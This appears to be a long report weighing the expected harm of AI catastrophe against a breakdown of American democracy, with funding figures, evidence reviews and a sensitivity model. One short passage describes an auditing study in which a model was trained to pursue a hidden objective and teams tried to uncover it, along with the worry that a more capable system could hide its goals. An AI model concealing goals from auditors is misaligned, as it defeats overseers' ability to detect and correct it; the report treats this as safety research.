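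Democracy may not fully recover after an autocrat loses power, for three reasons. Autocrats leave behind loyal judges and officials who can block reform. In Poland, for example, the constitutional court and a president allied with the old government obstructed the government elected in 2023. The winners may also want to keep the powers they inherit. Maithripala Sirisena won Sri Lanka's presidency in 2015 by promising to limit presidential power, then set off a constitutional crisis in 2018 by trying to install his autocratic predecessor as prime minister. Finally, conditions around the world have become less favourable to democracy, with more polarization and more propaganda from abroad.

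The criticism is a good reason not to count every U-turn as permanent. But the five-year test is demanding, since a country can fail it by slipping below the level it regained while still being a democracy. To estimate expected harm, we need to know how many years people spend under autocracy. A country that alternates between democracy and autocracy every five years is worse off than a stable democracy, but much better off than a country that never recovers.

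Hungary will be an important test. Orbán's rule lasted well beyond V-Dem's ten years, and his successor, Péter Magyar, won the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution. *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (Carothers, 2026) judged the news good overall four months after Magyar took office. The government had closed an office that Orbán's party had used to intimidate independent organizations, and had set up an agency to recover stolen public assets. Recovering the money would probably be slow, because the old government had legalized much of its corruption.

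Orbán also appointed allies to long terms as heads of the prosecution service, the media authority and the constitutional court. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?*, thinks that undoing the damage will be harder than winning the election was. Some voters also worry about the new government's two-thirds majority. One man celebrating in Budapest told reporters that it was hard to imagine any party with that many seats governing fairly. Hungary has shown that voters can remove a government like Orbán's after sixteen years, but it is too early to say whether the country's democracy will return to its earlier level.

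### How long autocracies last

The political scientist Barbara Geddes found in 1999 that military regimes had lasted about nine years on average, regimes built around one person about 15, and single-party regimes about 23. More recently, Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright reported that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and nearly 25 years since then. They suspect that digital surveillance is part of the reason.

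Geddes, Wright and Frantz found that about half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another. If each autocratic regime's fall has a 50% chance of bringing democracy, a country goes through two such regimes on average. Autocracy would then last an average of 20 years if each regime lasts ten years, and 50 years if each lasts 25.

A simpler way to estimate duration is to assume that an autocracy has the same chance *c* of becoming a democracy every year. Its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *c*)ⁿ, and adding these chances for every year gives the expected duration:

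1 + (1 − *c*) + (1 − *c*)² + … = 1/*c*.

A 20% yearly chance of recovery gives an expected duration of five years, a 5% chance gives 20 years, and a 2% chance gives 50.

The yearly chance of recovery, *c*, differs between countries. If half of all breakdowns were fragile, with a 20% chance, and half were entrenched, with a 2% chance, the average duration would be (5 + 50)/2 = 27.5 years. Applying the formula to the average chance, 11%, would give only about nine years.

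This example also gives another explanation for what V-Dem found about the first ten years. After a decade, most of the fragile regimes have gone, and 88% of the surviving regimes are entrenched. The survivors' average yearly chance of recovery has fallen from 11% to about 4%, although no individual regime has become stronger. The pattern alone therefore doesn't prove that time helps autocrats consolidate power, though V-Dem may well be right that it does. It would be a mistake to assume that a fragile regime can't be defeated after ten years.

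Now add a 1% chance that the regime never falls, and take "never" to mean 10,000 years. That possibility alone contributes 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 years to the expected duration, compared with about 27 years from all the ordinary cases together. Even a chance of 0.3% would contribute 30 years, slightly more than the rest. (This is about the same as 80,000 Hours' worldwide estimate for stable totalitarianism, but the chance for any one national breakdown should be much lower.)

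The result depends on humanity surviving long enough for the regime to last. If the chance of extinction is one in six every century, humanity can expect about five more centuries, and a 1% chance of permanent rule adds only about five expected years of tyranny. A person who thinks the future will probably be short therefore has less reason to fear permanent tyranny. Thorstad makes the same argument for placing less value on preventing extinction.

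### AI catastrophes with and without recovery

For extinction, *c* is zero. If we count only people alive now, and each loses 40 healthy years, the total loss is 320 billion healthy years. That is about 4,900 times the harm of the Chilean course in the earlier table, or about 540 times if a year without political freedom is as bad as losing a tenth of a healthy year. People who also count future generations would put the ratio far higher.

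The forecasts from the 2022 tournament suggest that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors. For example, terrorists might use AI to design a disease that killed 800 million people, or an army's AI might start a nuclear war by mistake. The loss would be at least 32 billion healthy years, but humanity could rebuild. If population growth quickly returned to today's rate of just under 1% a year, the population would recover within about 12 years. Europe's population took much longer to recover from the Black Death, which killed a third or more of its people in the 14th century, but European civilization continued.

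Recovery from an AI catastrophe would be less certain than recovery from a plague if the systems that caused it were still running. People would have to regain control of them, or at least prevent a second disaster, while hospitals, power grids and governments were failing. A system that killed relatively few people but kept control permanently could do more lasting harm than a war that killed a billion and then ended. Estimates of severity based only on deaths would wrongly rank the war as worse.

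## What additional money and effort could achieve

The larger risk isn't always the better place for the next dollar, because extra money usually achieves less in a field that already has plenty. One simple way to model this is to assume that each doubling of a field's spending removes the same share of the harm. The harm an extra dollar prevents is then proportional to

*E* × *t* ÷ *S*,

where *E* is the expected harm, *t* is the share of it that a doubling would remove, and *S* is what the field already spends.

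Suppose AI catastrophe has an expected harm of 10 points and democratic breakdown 4, and that doubling the spending on either would remove 1% of its harm. If AI safety already receives $2 billion a year, another $2 billion would prevent 0.1 points, or 0.05 per $1 billion. If work on democracy receives $500 million, another $500 million would prevent 0.04 points, or 0.08 per $1 billion. Extra money would then do more good for democracy, although AI is the larger risk. But if work on democracy already receives $10 billion, preventing the same 0.04 points would take another $10 billion, and extra money would do more than ten times as much good in AI safety. The ranking therefore depends heavily on current spending, *S*, and published estimates of spending on democracy differ several hundredfold.

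### How much each field already spends

Philanthropic spending on AI safety has roughly tripled in a year. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and bringing new people into the field, and that it expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The 13 funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, total about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. The 2026 total includes $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not yet published a list of its grants for AI resilience.

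That total leaves out the safety teams at AI companies. If those teams employed 1,000 people at a cost of $1 million each, including computing (both numbers are invented), counting them would add $1 billion. Some of their work mainly makes products more useful to customers, so a donor might count only part of the $1 billion. But the teams can also test systems that outsiders haven't seen.

Figures for democracy are older and harder to collect. Griffin, Lobeck and colleagues (2024) found in *Field in Focus* that the main public database showed American grants for democracy falling by half between 2017–18 and 2021–22. When they compared it with ten foundations' own figures for 2021–22, the database had missed 53% of the money on average. They concluded that funding had instead grown by 42% to 61%.

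The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Much Is Philanthropy Spending Toward a More Perfect Union?* (2024) gives a broader count. It covers donor-advised funds (accounts through which people give to charity) as well as foundations, and it includes efforts to reduce political division and help people feel they belong. The Democracy Funders Network, a group of donors, implied a still larger total when it estimated that partisan giving in 2024 would exceed $16 billion, about half of what the whole democracy field had raised in 2022.

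At the other extreme, 80,000 Hours gives a range of $10 million to $100 million for work related to totalitarianism. That range excludes nearly everything in the broader counts, because people who run polling stations or register voters are rarely trying to prevent permanent totalitarian rule.

| What is counted | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Work related to totalitarianism | $10 million to $100 million | 80,000 Hours |
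| Democracy grants from US foundations, yearly average for 2021–22 | $2.7 billion to $3.4 billion | Griffin and colleagues |
| Democracy grants from all US grant makers, 2022 | $9.7 billion | The Chronicle of Philanthropy |
| Money raised by the whole US democracy field, 2022 | About $32 billion | Democracy Funders Network |
| Philanthropy for AI safety, expected in 2026 | About $1.85 billion | Manifund |

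AI safety receives between 18 and 185 times as much funding as the defence of democracy on the narrowest count, but only a fifth as much on the Chronicle's count.

A broader count of spending on democracy could include election campaigns, the federal courts and defence. KJZZ's *Democrats — and Elon Musk — continue to dominate midterm campaign fundraising* (2026) reports that candidates and political groups had raised more than $15 billion since the start of 2025. Federal courts cost about $9 billion a year. The defence budget is roughly $1 trillion, but it pays for protection against invasion, which does little to stop an elected leader from dismantling a democracy.

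The most useful count of existing spending includes only money that pays for the same kind of work as the next dollar would. Campaign money makes another television advertisement less valuable, but it doesn't fund a lawyer defending a jailed journalist in Turkey. Much of it also goes to opposing campaigns, whose effects partly cancel out. 80,000 Hours similarly distinguishes the many people in governments, courts and universities who try to limit power in general from the very few who work on the ways AI could concentrate it. The general work also offers some protection against the AI danger, because independent courts could restrain a president who used AI to seize power.

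### Evidence on defending democracy

Researchers know a fair amount about a few tactics for protecting democracy, but very little about what most of them cost. The School for Moral Ambition, which runs fellowships for people who want to work on major social problems, considered a programme on democracy but dropped it for lack of evidence. It had looked at a review of 1,500 studies commissioned by USAID, most of which covered civic education and voter information. Far fewer covered institutional work, such as holding officials to account or supporting human rights defenders, and less than 15% of the studies included any data on cost.

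Power for Democracies, a nonpartisan research organisation that recommends groups to donors, tries to make reasonable choices despite these gaps. For its first project, it chose seven priority countries, including Turkey, Argentina and the United States, based on each country's importance, the seriousness of the threat and whether outside support could help. It scored about 35 tactics on the quality of the experiments behind them, their basis in theory and how well they suited the country. Researchers interviewed about five experts per country. Two researchers independently scored each promising organisation, and they also checked references with its previous funders.

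The first recommendations from this project were for groups in Argentina and Turkey that bring important court cases or provide legal support. Power for Democracies found reasonable evidence for such litigation, for nonviolent resistance and for campaigns to reform laws and courts. It found weaker evidence for training journalists and for involving citizens directly in decisions. Its research director admits that most interventions, in most countries, lack rigorous proof of a large effect on democracy, and the organisation hasn't yet finished evaluating its own impact.

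The main evidence for nonviolent resistance here is Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's comparison of 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. But people may choose peaceful methods where the regime is already weak, which would make those methods look more effective than they are. Chenoweth also later found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had fallen below 34% since 2010.

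Randomised trials are most common in work on elections, where researchers can contact some voters and not others, then see who votes. In a 2006 experiment in Michigan, letters that threatened to tell neighbours whether the recipients had voted raised turnout from about 30% to 38%. Changing people's minds is much harder. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in 2018, and their best estimate of the persuasive effect of campaign contact in general elections was zero.

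Donors can use such trials to compare programmes. Focus for Democracy's *Our Criteria* describes an evaluator that estimates "votes per $1,000" and favours close races and offices that matter for the rule of law. Suppose a programme produces ten net votes per $1,000, so that $1 million produces 10,000. If the result is equally likely to be anything from a loss by 200,000 votes to a win by 200,000, the extra votes have a 2.5% chance of changing the winner. If electing the better candidate would lower the chance of breakdown by one percentage point, the $1 million lowers it by 0.025 points, or 1 in 4,000. A trial can measure the ten votes per $1,000, but somebody has to guess how close the race will be and how much the winner matters.

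It may not even be clear which side extra votes would help. A reader asked Power for Democracies, which recommends the American group Freedom2Vote, how raising turnout would counter authoritarianism, since some of Trump's greatest supporters had been people who seldom vote. Higher turnout might be good for democracy whoever benefits, but that is a different reason for supporting the group.

For the 2026 elections, Power for Democracies favoured sending lawyers and independent monitors to contested districts, getting trusted local officials to explain how they keep voting secure, and warning voters about false claims before they encounter them. The midterms were peaceful, but this doesn't show whether any of these measures worked, because the defeats were clear and losing candidates might have accepted them anyway.

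### Evidence on AI safety and governance

Nobody can observe an AI catastrophe that safety work prevented. If the risk this century is 10%, there is a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe without any extra work. Evaluators therefore have to judge AI safety work by its intermediate results, as they do with work to protect democracy.

Some of those results are measurable. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only use the model from outside, failed. This is good evidence that auditors need such access, but weaker evidence that they could catch a more capable system that was trying to hide its goals.

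Most of the achievements funders describe are less closely tied to a measured fall in risk. Coefficient Giving points to larger research groups and faster decisions, including a $10 million grant it approved 12 days after the first conversation. It also committed $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for research on preventing unaligned AI. It treats its growing budget as a sign that it is finding more good opportunities, but budget growth doesn't measure how much those opportunities will reduce risk.

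Political work on AI has visible wins and losses, though these are also hard to interpret. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), Public First spent more than $63 million supporting candidates who favour stricter regulation, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which favours lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many people in safe seats. In a New York primary, Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and he lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him.

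### Whether the democracy field is crowded

Some effective altruists think the defence of democracy already has plenty of money and talent. Impala's *Democracy Hub Overview* lists 4,500 American nonprofits in the field and 30,000 funders. People have spent centuries trying to make democracies stable, so few easy gains should remain. Sceptics also doubt that a movement with many scientists and programmers has much to teach experienced campaigners. They want to see a particular lawsuit against the Trump administration that lacks money or lawyers before they accept that such work is neglected.

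People on the other side answer that money in a large field can still be spent badly. Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation that recommends charities, helped launch Power for Democracies because it couldn't find a systematic evaluation of what works. If some groups achieve much more than others, better advice could be valuable even where extra donations are not. For example, an evaluator that costs $1 million and moves $20 million to groups that are 50% more effective does as much good as an extra $10 million in donations to the original groups. This is easier in a large field because there is more money to redirect.

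This depends on donors taking the advice and on the evaluator choosing better than the donors would have. Power for Democracies calls the size of that improvement an open question. The missing evidence behind the School for Moral Ambition's decision is a reason to fund research, but it also makes it harder to recommend anything now.

The evidence of neglect is stronger outside the United States. *Post-U.S. International Democracy Support* (Youngs and Carothers 2026) reports that the American government ended most of its democracy aid in 2025, that France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden also made cuts, and that few new foundations filled the gap. The American totals for 2022 don't reflect these changes. A donor who thinks the United States matters most because companies there are building advanced AI may still prefer to give there, but the cuts to aid abroad don't show that democracy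 work within the United States is short of money.

In the United States, the funders Griffin and colleagues surveyed most often said that election administration and work on media policy and misinformation were underfunded. This is modest evidence that the two areas need more money, since most of these funders already funded both and people commonly think their own field needs more.

### The risk of taking sides

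The more serious objection for people who work on AI is that they could lose political allies by funding the defence of democracy. From January 2027, a Republican president will be able to veto a Democratic Congress's bills, so a new AI law will probably need support from both parties. If Republican officials come to see AI safety groups as part of the opposition, those groups could lose influence over legislation and the agencies that carry it out.

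AI funders seem to value their independence. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures announced in October 2026 that by default they would donate their stakes in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they would have no financial interest in the policies they fund. On the industry side, the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Leading the Future planned to support candidates of either party. These choices suggest that both camps fear looking biased, but they don't show that work on democracy has damaged AI policy.

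A possible answer is to fund only nonpartisan work. In an article for donors, Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, warns that helping one side beat the other is funding politics, not democracy, and advises donors to include conservatives. But the same article says the Republican Party has "seemingly abandoned its commitment to democratic norms and institutions", a description many conservatives would call partisan. Even a project that treats both parties alike may look hostile to the party in power, because court cases over abuse of office are usually against the current government.

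The risk is larger for a group that drafts AI bills with Republican legislators than for a donor who never lobbies. Separate organisations can also do the two kinds of work, though the public may still connect them if they share a funder. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that planned to give up to $100 million to AI safety in 2026, also supports work on democracy, so at least one large funder thinks it can do both.

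### When a closing window matters

Democracy groups often receive money too late to use it well. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes a cycle in which donations surge before an election and fall sharply afterwards, forcing groups to lay off staff they will need again. The All by April campaign asked donors to give earlier in 2024, and 45% of the nonprofits that Democracy Fund surveyed received more in the first four months of that year than in the same months of 2022. Some of that increase may have happened anyway, because 2024 was a presidential election year.

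The foundation has also said that "there is still a window to change course" and promised to move its money faster. But urgency alone doesn't justify taking money from AI. Suppose a donor will make one gift this year and an equal one next year, with these invented benefits:

| Gift | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 9 | 3 |
| AI safety | 10 | 9 |

A donor determined to support both causes should start with democracy, which would do 18 units of good in total, compared with 13 in the opposite order. But giving to AI safety in both years would do 19. The closing window changes the best overall plan only if a gift to democracy this year does more than 10 units of good.

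The time left to influence AI may also be limited. Coefficient Giving thinks that transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and that money now is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. It also expects a wave of new donations to AI safety. If those donations come, a later gift to AI safety will probably achieve less than one made today, which weakens the case for supporting democracy first and returning to AI afterwards.

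Careful evaluation also takes time. Power for Democracies needed nine months to produce its first recommendations, and it paused its work on Hungary when a proposed law threatened to restrict foreign funding of civil society. Hungarians later voted Orbán out of office. The pause may have been right, since foreign money could have endangered recipients, but the case shows how hard it is to predict where opportunities will appear. The months after an election, when other donors lose interest, are a good time to find and fund groups for the next one.

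### Why an individual's answer may differ

A large funder's best choice for its next $100 million may be a poor guide to one person's choice of career. Coefficient Giving says that staff time, more than money, limits how much it can achieve, and that AI safety has more promising projects than people to run them. An experienced manager or researcher might therefore do more good by working in AI safety than by donating to it.

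Suppose an average person does 10 units of good a year in AI safety and 4 in defending democracy. An election lawyer who is three times as productive as average in defending democracy, but half as productive in AI safety, would do 12 units a year defending democracy and 5 in AI safety. The lawyer should work on democracy even though most people should choose AI safety. Similarly, 80,000 Hours says working on AI-enabled power concentration is probably the best option for people who are well placed to do it, although it doesn't recommend this to most readers.

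Individuals can also do things that foundations can't. In the 2026 elections, an American citizen could give up to $3,500 per election directly to a federal candidate, which charitable foundations were barred from doing. A volunteer can monitor a polling station without having to consider the effect on a billion-dollar grant programme, though someone negotiating AI legislation with both parties may reasonably leave that work to others.

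## A worked comparison and the assumptions that change its result

With mid-range inputs, the expected harm of an AI catastrophe before 2100 is about 40 times that of a breakdown of American democracy in the same period. Several reasonable changes to the inputs shrink this ratio, and a few make democratic breakdown the greater expected harm. The figure comes from an illustrative model made for this report, not from a published estimate. The model is more useful for identifying which disagreements matter than for settling them.

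### The model

Let *pD* be the chance that American democracy breaks down at some point before 2100, and *pA* the chance that AI kills at least 10% of humanity in the same period. If democracy breaks down, there is a chance *q* that the autocracy becomes permanent. *B* is the harm of a temporary breakdown, *L* the harm of a permanent one and *X* the average harm of an AI catastrophe. Then

expected harm of breakdown = *pD*[(1 − *q*)*B* + *qL*]

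expected harm of AI catastrophe = *pA* × *X*.

Setting the two equal and dividing by *pD* gives *B* + *q*(*L* − *B*) = *pA* × *X*/*pD*. The break-even value of *q* is therefore

*q* = (*pA* × *X*/*pD* − *B*)/(*L* − *B*).

A result below zero means breakdown is the larger expected harm even if it is always temporary, and a result above 100% means it is the smaller expected harm even if it is always permanent.

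If permanent autocracy is as bad as extinction and a temporary breakdown is negligible beside either, then *L* = *X* and *B* = 0, and the break-even is *pA*/*pD*. Suppose *pD* is 10%. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put extinction by AI at 3%, so the two expected harms would be equal if 30% of breakdowns became permanent. The superforecasters' figure of about 0.4% lowers the break-even to 4%.

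But *L* may be far below *X* when only one country loses its democracy. A permanent tyranny over Americans, who are about 4% of humanity, would leave everyone else free, and its subjects would still be alive. If life under it were half as good as life in freedom, the harm would be about 2% of the harm of extinction, and the break-even values of 30% and 4% would rise to an impossible 1,500% and 200%. *L* could be higher because a regime entrenched in a great power could also influence questions such as who governs space, as 80,000 Hours points out. *L* comes close to *X* only if the regime ends up controlling most of the world.

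### Choosing the inputs

The historical record of rich democracies suggests that the risk of democratic breakdown is at most about 0.3% a year, or 20% by 2100. Extending the political scientists' estimate of 8% by 2032 at a constant yearly rate gives about 64% by 2100, but that method tends to exaggerate long-run risks. The model uses 30%.

A forecast of a milder event is the wrong source for *pD*. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US continuously be a Liberal Democracy* implied an 18% chance that the country would lose that status by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2050. By V-Dem's measure, the US lost it in 2025, but voters could still remove their government.

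For *pA*, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives two figures for 2100. A panel of experts surveyed in May and June put the chance at 5%, and the median forecast from four leading AI models in September was 12.3%. This comparison uses the experts' 5%. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan advises the expert panel and thinks highly of it, even though he rejects forecasts of extinction by AI.

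Measured in billions of healthy years of life lost, the harm is 320 for extinction and 32 for a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity. The tournament's AI experts estimated that about a quarter of AI catastrophes would end in extinction. If the rest each kill 10% of humanity, the average harm of an AI catastrophe is *X* = 0.25 × 320 + 0.75 × 32 = 104.

A temporary breakdown lasts 20 years in the model, and each year without political freedom is as bad as losing 5% of a healthy year. For 343 million people, the loss is about 0.34 billion healthy years. Expected killings, using the earlier mix of Hungarian, Chilean and Cambodian courses, add only 0.003 billion, so *B* is about 0.35 billion. A permanent regime would probably be harsher, so each year lived under it counts as the loss of half a healthy year. People alive now would live under it for about 40 years, which makes *L* about 7 billion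 healthy years.

The model sets *q* at 1%, which is mostly guesswork. Using 46%, the share of recent breakdowns in V-Dem's data that had no quick U-turn, would be far too high and would make the expected harm of breakdown about eight times as large. At 1%, the chance of a permanent American autocracy is 0.3%, the same as 80,000 Hours' estimate of the worldwide risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly a century. The comparison is loose, because their figure seems to leave out regimes confined to one country. A president who uses AI to rule forever must be counted under *q* and not under *pA*.

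### Three cases

The middle column below includes future generations, assuming humanity would otherwise last 10,000 years at its present size. Extinction would then mean losing 80,000 billion healthy years. The last column again counts only people alive now, and replaces the expert panel's AI forecast with the one superforecasters made in 2022. The superforecasters also thought a smaller share of catastrophes would end in extinction.

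| | People alive now | Future generations too | People alive now, superforecasters' AI figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *pD* | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| *q* | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| *pA* | 5% | 5% | 2.13% |
| *B* | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| *L* | 7 | 1,700 | 7 |
| *X* | 104 | 20,000 | 83 |
| Expected harm of breakdown | 0.125 | 5.2 | 0.125 |
| Expected harm of AI catastrophe | 5.2 | 1,000 | 1.8 |
| Break-even *q* | 255% | 196% | 83% |
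| Break-even *q* if the regime rules the world | 11% | 8% | 3.5% |

AI catastrophe has the larger expected harm in every column, by factors of 42, 190 and 14. Counting future generations widens the gap, but a permanent tyranny would harm them too, which limits the increase. Assuming a longer future barely changes the comparison. If humanity would otherwise last a million years instead of 10,000, *L* and *X* both grow a hundredfold and their ratio stays the same.

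The bottom row matters most for people who fear a worldwide regime. A *q* of 1% is still below all three break-even values. But with the highest inputs tried earlier, 80,000 Hours' calculation gave an 18% risk of stable totalitarianism. If a quarter of that risk came from an American breakdown, *q* would be 15%, which is enough in all three cases.

### A nearer end date

Ending the comparison in 2100 raises the expected harm of AI relative to that of democratic breakdown, because forecasters expect most of the danger from AI to come after 2030. The chance of breakdown by 2032 is about 8%, and each breakdown destroys an average of 0.42 billion healthy years, so the expected harm is 33 million healthy years. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, and the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives 0.0001% for extinction. Together these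 amount to an expected harm of only 3.5 million healthy years, so with an end date around 2030 the expected harm of breakdown would be more than nine times as large.

Those forecasts are from 2022, however, and the 2026 expert panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. Even if no such catastrophe caused extinction, the expected harm would be 96 million healthy years lost, about three times that of breakdown. Someone who cares mainly about the next few years therefore can't use the model until they decide whose AI forecast to trust.

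### When breakdown changes the risk from AI

Now let *d* be the rise in the probability of an AI catastrophe that a breakdown would cause. This adds a term to the harm of breakdown:

*pD* × *d* × *X*.

If *d* is one percentage point, the indirect harm is 0.30 × 0.01 × 104 = 0.31 billion healthy years, two and a half times the total direct harm of breakdown. The indirect harm exceeds the direct harm once *d* passes 0.4 points, or 0.09 points if future generations count. For a longtermist, nearly the whole case for protecting democracy could therefore depend on *d*, which nobody has measured.

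The argument in *Destabilization of the United States* implies a positive *d*, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a rough idea of how large it could be. The median expert forecast a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and forecasts were roughly five times as high if it is rapid. If a breakdown turned slow progress into rapid progress, *d* could be about eight percentage points, but that is a very large effect to expect from a change of government in one country.

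Forecasters could try to estimate *d* by predicting AI risk separately with and without a breakdown. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists "if" questions like these among the remaining challenges. Even perfect answers could mislead. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that breakdown has no effect on AI at all:

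| AI progress | Chance of breakdown | Chance of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50% | 8% |
| Slow | 10% | 2% |

These figures give the model's overall probabilities of 30% for breakdown and 5% for AI catastrophe. The chance of AI catastrophe is 7% in futures with a breakdown and 4.1% in futures without one. This gap of almost three points exists only because fast progress makes both events more likely, and the true *d* is zero.

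The extra term can also lead to double counting, because an overall *pA* of 5% already includes the AI catastrophes that follow a breakdown. With *d* at one point, the risk if democracy survives is 5% − (30% × 1%) = 4.7%. The 0.31 billion healthy years can go in the row for breakdown or the row for AI, but not both. The total is 5.3 billion either way. Moving the 0.31 billion to breakdown raises its harm to 0.44 billion and cuts AI's to 4.9 billion, which is still 11 times as large. The two harms would be equal only if a breakdown raised the risk of an AI catastrophe from about 2.6% to 10.7%.

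A funder who credits each project with everything it would prevent can't add the benefits of two projects together, because they overlap. With *d* at one point, preventing a breakdown saves 0.42 billion healthy years directly and another 1.04 billion through lower AI risk, for a total of 1.46 billion. If safety research halved the risk from AI under every kind of government, *d* would halve too, and the total would fall to 0.94 billion.

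A negative *d* means that autocracy makes AI safer. If *d* is minus one point, the net expected harm of breakdown is 0.125 − 0.312 = −0.19 billion healthy years, so on these assumptions preventing a breakdown would do more harm than good. The net harm changes sign at −0.4 points, or at about −0.09 points with future generations included, and no one can estimate *d* that precisely. Anyone who defends democracy on expected harm alone needs at least a reason to think that *d* is not negative.

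### Replacing single numbers with ranges

A sensitivity analysis examines how much of the uncertainty in a result comes from each input. The most common method is to vary one input and hold the others fixed, though Tarantola and Saltelli's *Sensitivity Analysis should go Global* criticises it. The table below applies this method to the first case, with *d* at zero. The last column shows the expected harm of AI catastrophe divided by that of breakdown, which is 42 before any input is changed.

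| Input | Range | Ratio at the low and high ends |
|---|---|---|
| *pA* | 0.12% to 20% | 1 and 166 |
| *B* | 0.07 to 1.7 | 124 and 10 |
| *pD* | 10% to 60% | 125 and 21 |
| *X* | 61 to 176 | 24 and 70 |
| *q* | 0.1% to 10% | 49 and 17 |
| *L* | 0.7 to 14 | 49 and 36 |

The range for *pA* comes from a debate the Forecasting Research Institute organised in 2023. The report's abstract gives 0.12% for the sceptical group and 20% for the concerned group. These are forecasts of existential catastrophe, which would do more harm than the average catastrophe in the model, so a ratio of 1 slightly understates the expected harm from AI. The range for *B* covers weights on political freedom from 1% to 20%, and its upper end also includes a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of a war that kills 10% of humanity.

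*pA* changes the result most, but only because its range includes estimates from people who disagree strongly. If the range were 2% to 12%, roughly the spread between the panels' medians, *pA* would change the ratio sixfold. *B* changes it more than twelvefold and would then matter most, so the ranking of inputs is only as reliable as the ranges chosen for them.

Changing one input at a time also misses most combinations. If *pA* is 0.12% and *B* is 1.7, breakdown is the larger expected harm by a factor of four, but no single row of the table shows this. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* makes the objection geometrically. If all the combinations of two inputs form a square, changing one input at a time never leaves the circle inside it, which covers 79% of the area. With six inputs, the corresponding ball fills only 8% of the space.

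A better test varies everything together. *B*, *q* and *L* affect the result only through the average harm per breakdown, so treat that as one input with a range of 0.1 to 2. Assume that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, that the logarithm of each input follows a bell curve, and that the inputs are independent. The ratio is a product and quotient of four inputs, so its logarithm is a sum and difference, and the variances add:

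| Input | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| *pA* | 66% |
| Average harm per breakdown | 23% |
| *pD* | 8% |
| *X* | 3% |

The median ratio of harm from AI catastrophe to harm from democratic breakdown is about 15, with a 90% range from 0.6 to 340, and there is an 8% chance that breakdown is the larger harm. Two of the four inputs produce almost nine-tenths of the uncertainty. This pattern is common enough that *The future of sensitivity analysis* mentions a rule of thumb for it, "sparsity of factors".

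The median is lower than the original 42 mainly because the midpoint of the range for *pA*, on a logarithmic scale, is 1.5%. The average of *pA* is still about 5% because a few high values raise it. Averaged over all the possibilities, the expected harms are 5.7 billion healthy years for AI and 0.19 billion for breakdown. The ratio of these averages, about 29, is the figure to use when comparing expected harm.

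The weakest assumption is that *pA* and the harm from breakdown are independent. AI powerful enough to kill hundreds of millions of people could probably also keep a ruler in office, so the two should tend to rise together. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the chance that breakdown is the larger harm falls from 8% to under 4%.

### What better information would be worth

Reducing the largest uncertainty is not always worth the money, because information has no value for a decision it can't change. Suppose a grant could remove either one thousandth of the expected harm of AI catastrophe or one hundredth of the expected harm of democratic breakdown. In the first case of the model, the grant would save an expected 5.2 million healthy years if spent on AI and 1.25 million if spent on democracy, so the funder chooses AI.

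Now suppose *pA* is equally likely to be 0.5% or 9.5%. The average is still 5%, but the AI grant would save only 0.52 million healthy years if the low figure is right, and 9.88 million if the high one is. A funder who could learn which was right would switch to democracy in the low case:

(9.88 + 1.25)/2 ≈ 5.57 million,

a gain of about 7%. It would be worth spending up to 6.6% of the budget on a study that gave a certain answer. If the democracy grant also removed only a thousandth of the harm, it would save 0.125 million healthy years, the funder would choose AI in both cases, and the study would be worth nothing.

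Results from real studies are much weaker. The AI models in the Forecasting Research Institute's September exercise also estimated how their forecasts would change with the next six months of AI progress, measured by a combined benchmark score. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Changing *pA* by that factor would not reverse the ranking in any of the three cases.

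Historians can improve the estimates in *B* of how long autocracies last and how many people they kill, but most of *B* comes from the weight given to political freedom, which donors have to choose for themselves.

Research on *d* could be worth far more to someone who works on democracy. Suppose *d* is equally likely to be plus or minus one point. Preventing a breakdown then saves 1.46 billion healthy years if *d* is positive and loses 0.62 billion if it is negative, for an average gain of 0.42 billion. A funder who knew the sign of *d* would act only when it was positive and would save 0.73 billion on average, about 75% more. A funder could start by comparing how democracies and autocracies have handled other dangerous technologies, such as nuclear power and research on deadly viruses, though no study will establish the sign with certainty.
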